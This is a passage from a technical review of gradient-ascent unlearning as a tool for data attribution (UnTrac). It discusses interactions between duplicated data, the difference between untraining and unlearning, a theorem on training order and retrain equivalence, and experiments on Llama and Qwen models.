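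For A and A′, the new term raises the estimate from +0.30 to +0.40, which is still far too low. The remaining error comes from δ, which predicts that θ rises by 0.44 when it rises by 1.33. With the correct rise, the formula gives the exact value, +1.78.

Heo and colleagues tested the formula on six combinations of small models and datasets, using groups of similar examples. In all six, it ranked the groups more accurately than the ordinary influence function, raising the Spearman correlation with retraining by up to 0.67. They also used it to choose fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B. Choosing examples by adding up their individual scores produced a redundant set, and the resulting model averaged 57.3 on seven benchmarks, below the 63.0 from random selection. Accounting for interactions raised the average to 66.9. The Llama experiment supports the idea that interactions matter in language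 models, but it tested data selection and didn't compare the estimates with retraining.

UnTrac accounts for some interactions because it unlearns a whole corpus together and measures the actual test loss. It leaves out interactions between the corpus and the rest of the training data, which account for the difference between +0.28 and +1.78.

The gap can be just as large in trained networks. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained models on records of chess games. They left every move in the text but removed some of the moves made in response to check from the training loss. They then measured the odds that a model gives a legal escape from check rather than a move that leaves the king under attack. Compared with a model trained on every move that does equally well on other positions, keeping only a fraction f of these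 moves changes the log odds by

ln[(f + τ) / (1 + τ)]

where τ measures how much the rest of the data teaches about escaping check. Early in training, τ was about 0.15. The formula then predicts that removing half of the moves lowers the log odds by 0.57, and removing all of them lowers it by 2.04. Later, τ fell to about 0.014, and the corresponding figures are 0.68 and 4.28. Removing everything thus had about six times the effect of removing half, much as in the duplicate example.

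### Untraining and unlearning

Researchers often use "unlearning" for both removing A and removing everything like A, which are different goals. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) proposes separate names for them. Untraining removes the effect of particular examples, so the result should match a model retrained without them. Unlearning removes a behaviour or concept, so the result should match a model retrained without any example of it, including examples outside the forget set. If A and A′ are the only examples of some concept, untraining A should give θ = 1 and unlearning the concept should give θ = 2. The two goals are the same when the forget set contains every example of the concept.

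The terminology isn't settled. *Position* proposes reserving the word "unlearning" for what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. It classifies gradient ascent as a way of suppressing particular outputs. Such suppression doesn't, in general, guarantee that the model will match one retrained without the data.

Triantafillou and colleagues also use two measures of how an example affects a model, both from earlier work:

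- Self-influence is how much training on an example raises the probability that the model predicts that same example correctly.
- Cross-influence is how much training on an example raises the probability that the model predicts a different example correctly.

Self-influence and cross-influence both compare models trained with and without an example, averaged over the randomness in training. A picture of a cat labeled "chair" has high self-influence, because a model would hardly ever predict that label without training on the picture. It may have little cross-influence on other pictures.

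Measuring a dataset's influence on a test text requires untraining. This influence is a form of cross-influence, measured by the loss instead of the probability of a correct prediction, and doesn't include self-influence. A list of random phone numbers might have high self-influence, since a model can't predict the numbers without having seen them, but almost no cross-influence on toxic sentences. Its correct UnTrac score on those sentences would be about zero, however much gradient ascent raises the loss on the phone numbers. If other corpora duplicate a corpus, it could have little influence of either kind. The correct unlearned model would then be almost the same as the original, but gradient ascent would still change the model.

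Ascent can also make a model forget too much, as GRACE's shuffled-text rule probably does. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues give a precise standard for how much is too much when the forgotten data is a random sample of the training data. A model retrained without the sample should do about as well on it as on new data from the same source. For a classifier retrained without a random sample of 1,000 examples, the probability that its accuracy on the sample differs from its accuracy on new data by five percentage points or more is at most 1.3%. By the same reasoning, a language model that has unlearned a random half of Wikipedia should still predict that half about as well as it predicts new Wikipedia articles.

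The chess experiments give an idea of what a model can do without a particular kind of training data. Marosi and Antal trained some models only on games in which no check occurs. At the first check in a new game, these models ranked the player's move above the other legal replies in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models trained normally. Another model, trained on all the games but without learning from the replies to check, gave nearly half of its probability to moves that were illegal only because the king was in check. These models could still rank good replies above other legal ones, but had trouble separating legal replies from illegal ones. Gradient ascent on the replies would instead lower the probability of the good moves themselves.

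### Effects on similar texts

Gradient ascent is closer to untraining if it affects only the exact texts in the forget set, and closer to unlearning a concept if it also weakens the model on similar texts. Recent experiments have found some of both.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, fine-tuned language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on questions and answers, including 50 similar versions of each target question. They then unlearned only the target and measured how closely the model's answers to the similar questions matched the reference answers. With seven of eight methods on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the match got worse but stayed better than before fine-tuning. The other method damaged the model so badly that it couldn't answer the questions. Including the similar versions in the training data also left more of the target answer intact after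 unlearning. When the similar questions appeared only in the test data, unlearning the target again removed only part of the model's ability to answer them.

Xu and colleagues consider this a failure to remove the target's full influence. They say the same of image models retrained without the target, because what those models learned from similar images was still enough to recover a close match to it. For attribution, though, a retrained model is correct by definition, and it should keep what it learned from similar examples. An unlearned model should keep the same amount. The language experiments don't establish whether it does, because they don't include retraining.

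These results may also understate how far UnTrac's updates spread. Both gradient ascent methods that Xu and colleagues used also trained on the remaining data or kept the model's predictions on it close to the original ones. The remaining data included the similar questions, so these methods directly helped preserve the model's answers to them, which UnTrac does not do.

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that gradient ascent in one language makes a model forget in other languages too. The effect was often stronger between languages that share a script or family, and when the model had seen more of the language used for unlearning. A Spanish corpus might therefore get a high influence score for a Portuguese test text, even if the model learned the relevant facts from Portuguese sources and would still know them after retraining without the Spanish corpus.

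### The order of training

Differences in training history can cause errors even without duplicated data. An unlearned model meets retrain equivalence if it makes the same predictions as a model retrained without the forget set. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that methods using only gradients from the forget set can't generally achieve this when the model learned its data in stages.

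A version of the one-parameter example shows why. Suppose training starts at θ = 1 and has one stage for each dataset. Each stage moves θ halfway to the value with the lowest loss on its dataset, which is 0 for A and 2 for B. Training on A and then B moves θ from 1 to 0.5 to 1.25. Training on B and then A moves it from 1 to 1.5 to 0.75. Training without A moves θ from 1 to 1.5, whichever order the developer originally used.

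| Order of training | θ after training | True influence of A | Score after 2 ascent steps | Score after 7 ascent steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1.25 | +0.34 | +0.36 | +2.19 |
| B, then A | 0.75 | +0.84 | +0.13 | +0.79 |

Dataset A has more influence when the model trains on it last, because no later training has weakened its effect. But gradient ascent gives A a lower score in that case. The model has just learned A, so the loss on A has a smaller gradient and ascent starts more slowly. Two ascent steps are about right for one order and seven for the other, and a developer who has only the finished model can't tell which number to use.

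### The theorem

Yu and colleagues prove their result for linear regression with more parameters than training examples. Each stage of training minimises

‖Xθ − y‖² + μ‖θ − θ_previous‖²

where X holds the inputs, y holds the values the model should predict, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The second term keeps the parameters close to their values after the previous stage, with a strength set by μ. One model trains on dataset A and then B, and another on B and then A. Both then take the same number of ascent steps on the same forget set, which has k examples with inputs X_U and correct values y_U.

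Let Δₜ be the difference between the two models' parameters after t steps. The correct values y_U enter both updates in the same way, so they cancel, leaving

Δₜ = (I + M)Δₜ₋₁ = (I + M)ᵗΔ₀, where M = (2η/k) X_Uᵀ X_U

Here I is the identity matrix and η is the learning rate. Each ascent step is proportional to the model's current errors on the forget set, so two models with different errors take different steps, and the gap between them grows by a fixed percentage each time. In the one-parameter example, M is 0.1 and the two models start 0.5 apart. After 20 steps of ascent on A, they are 3.4 apart. Ordinary training on A would multiply the gap by 0.9 at each step, shrinking it to 0.06 after 20 steps.

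The theorem gives a lower bound on how much the two models' predictions differ. Let d be the average squared difference between their predictions on m test inputs. From some step t₀ onwards,

d ≥ (σ²‖PΔ₀‖² / 4m) (1 + ρ)²ᵗ

PΔ₀ is the part of the initial difference that lies in directions covered by the forget set's inputs. The number σ measures how much changes in those directions affect the test predictions, and ρ is a growth rate that depends on the learning rate and the forget set. Under the theorem's assumptions, all three are greater than zero with probability one. With ρ = 0.1, the lower bound doubles about every 3.6 steps.

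If both unlearned models made nearly the same predictions as the retrained model, they would also make nearly the same predictions as each other. The theorem rules this out after enough steps, so at most one can be close to the retrained model. Ascent also doesn't change any initial difference outside the directions covered by the forget set, however long unlearning continues.

The theorem compares the two models after the same number of steps. It doesn't rule out choosing a different stopping point for each, as the one-parameter example would require, but UnTrac doesn't have the information needed to make that choice.

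### Experiments with language models

The exponential growth depends on the squared loss, so the proof doesn't cover language models. Yu and colleagues therefore tested five Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model in four stages:

- following instructions
- answering questions about the fictitious authors in TOFU
- solving the mathematics problems in GSM8K
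- refusing unsafe requests

The refusal stage came first, second, third or last in training, while the other three stages stayed in the same order. This gave four versions of each model, all with the same retrained counterpart, which went through only the other three stages. The refusals were then unlearned for one pass with gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO, a variant of NPO that doesn't refer back to the original model.

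The table shows how much gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of "Sorry, I can not assist you" and 20 similar phrases.

| Model | Refusals learned first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.89 | 5.34 | 6.35 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.85 | 7.20 | 8.22 | 2.92 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5.33 | 10.08 | 8.14 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.12 | 1.37 | 2.70 | −0.86 |

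Gradient ascent had the least effect in every model when the refusals came last, which Yu and colleagues call the recency effect. In the largest Qwen model, the refusals even became slightly more likely. NPO gave the same pattern in all five models, and SimNPO did in the three Llama models. The 13- and 14-billion-parameter models used half the learning rate of the others, so the rows aren't directly comparable.

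For attribution, the effect on other text matters more. Yu and colleagues also report the absolute change in the average log-probability of the correct TOFU answers after unlearning the refusals. If those answers were the test text, this would be the absolute value of the refusal dataset's UnTrac score. The following figures for gradient ascent come from their results.

| Model | Refusals learned first | Second | Third | Last |
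|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.71 | 1.27 | 2.92 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.50 | 1.15 | 3.07 | 0.67 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.56 | 2.92 | 3.37 | 1.57 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.96 | 0.56 |

The same dataset can therefore get very different scores depending on when the model learned it. In the smallest Llama model, the score is nearly eight times as large when the refusals come third as when they come last. The change in GSM8K accuracy after gradient ascent also depends on the order, varying by 24 percentage points across the four versions of Llama 2 13B and by 28 points for Qwen2.5 14B.

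Some of this variation could be correct, since a dataset's true influence can also depend on when the model learned it. But for both Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, two versions of the model made almost the same predictions before unlearning and diverged once it began. Retraining without the refusals would give the same model for both versions, and their losses were almost the same before unlearning, so the refusals' true influence on the TOFU answers must have been almost the same too. Once the two versions' scores diverge, at least one score must be wrong. The experiments can't show which, because they don't include the retrained model.

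Most of the models had only one training run for each order, but Yu and colleagues repeated the unlearning with four random seeds for Qwen2.5 1.5B. The results were close for the first few steps and then spread out. The differences between orders also persisted across several learning rates.

The order of training also affected whether forgetting spread to similar text. In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on two compliant answers and a refusal for each of 40 unsafe requests, in six different orders. They then unlearned one of the compliant answers. The other became much less likely only in the two orders where the unlearned answer had come first. Ascent on one text may therefore act more like untraining or more like unlearning a concept, depending on the model's training history.

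The recency effect could be a particular problem for a developer comparing datasets from successive stages of fine-tuning, because the last dataset would tend to look less influential than it was. *f-INE* reported a similar effect for a training sample under older attribution methods.

### Where the objections apply

The theorem applies only to training in stages. If a developer shuffles all the corpora together, none is more recent than another, so the recency effect shouldn't favour any of them. But most language models go through several stages of fine-tuning after pretraining, so a developer who unlearns a pretraining corpus from a finished chatbot would be unlearning data the model learned much earlier.

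The theorem also covers only methods that use gradients from the forget set alone. Yu and colleagues conclude that, after staged training, an unlearning method that uses only the forget set and has no knowledge of the training history can't match retraining. The theorem doesn't cover methods that also train on the remaining data, but these need more computation and can overcorrect for duplicates.

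Attribution may not need retrain equivalence. The theorem compares two models with different training histories, but UnTrac compares several datasets in one model. If that model's history changed every dataset's score by the same factor, the ranking would stay the same. However, the recency effect suggests that history could affect datasets from different stages differently. Yu and colleagues unlearned only the refusals, so their results don't show whether a ranking of all four datasets would change. The example with datasets A and C shows that duplicates can reverse a ranking even when training has no separate stages.

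There is also a positive result for gradient ascent. Melamed and colleagues proved that a single step can succeed in certain two-layer networks. They study classifiers that have trained for a long time, whose parameters are then approximately a weighted sum with one term for each training example:

θ ≈ λ₁y₁∇N(x₁) + λ₂y₂∇N(x₂) + …

Here N is the network's output, yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ (1 or −1), and λᵢ is its weight. An ascent step on one example subtracts a multiple of that example's term, so a step of the right size removes the term completely. The result is close to a retrained network if retraining without that example would leave the other examples' weights about the same. For two-layer networks, several models can approximately meet the conditions that a retrained network would satisfy, so the theorem doesn't prove that the unlearned network matches the retrained one.

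The proof requires the training examples to be almost orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of any two inputs is close to zero. With ten examples and 100 neurons, no dot product can exceed 0.0000025, whereas an example and its exact copy have a dot product of about 1. The proof fails for duplicates because both copies contribute to keeping the model's prediction correct. Retraining without one copy would give the other a larger weight to compensate, but gradient ascent only deletes a term and leaves the other weights unchanged.

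The right step size also differs between examples. With the logistic loss, it is λᵢ/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. If p is 0.99, the step size is 100λᵢ, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. Melamed and colleagues extend the result to several examples at once, but each example still needs its own step size. UnTrac uses the same learning rate throughout.

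Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, study the extreme case, in which a model fits all of its training data perfectly. The gradients are then zero, so gradient ascent doesn't change the model. The original model also fits the remaining data perfectly, so it can't be distinguished from a retrained model by its low loss on that data. They therefore look for the simplest model that still fits the remaining data, which requires gradients from that data as well.
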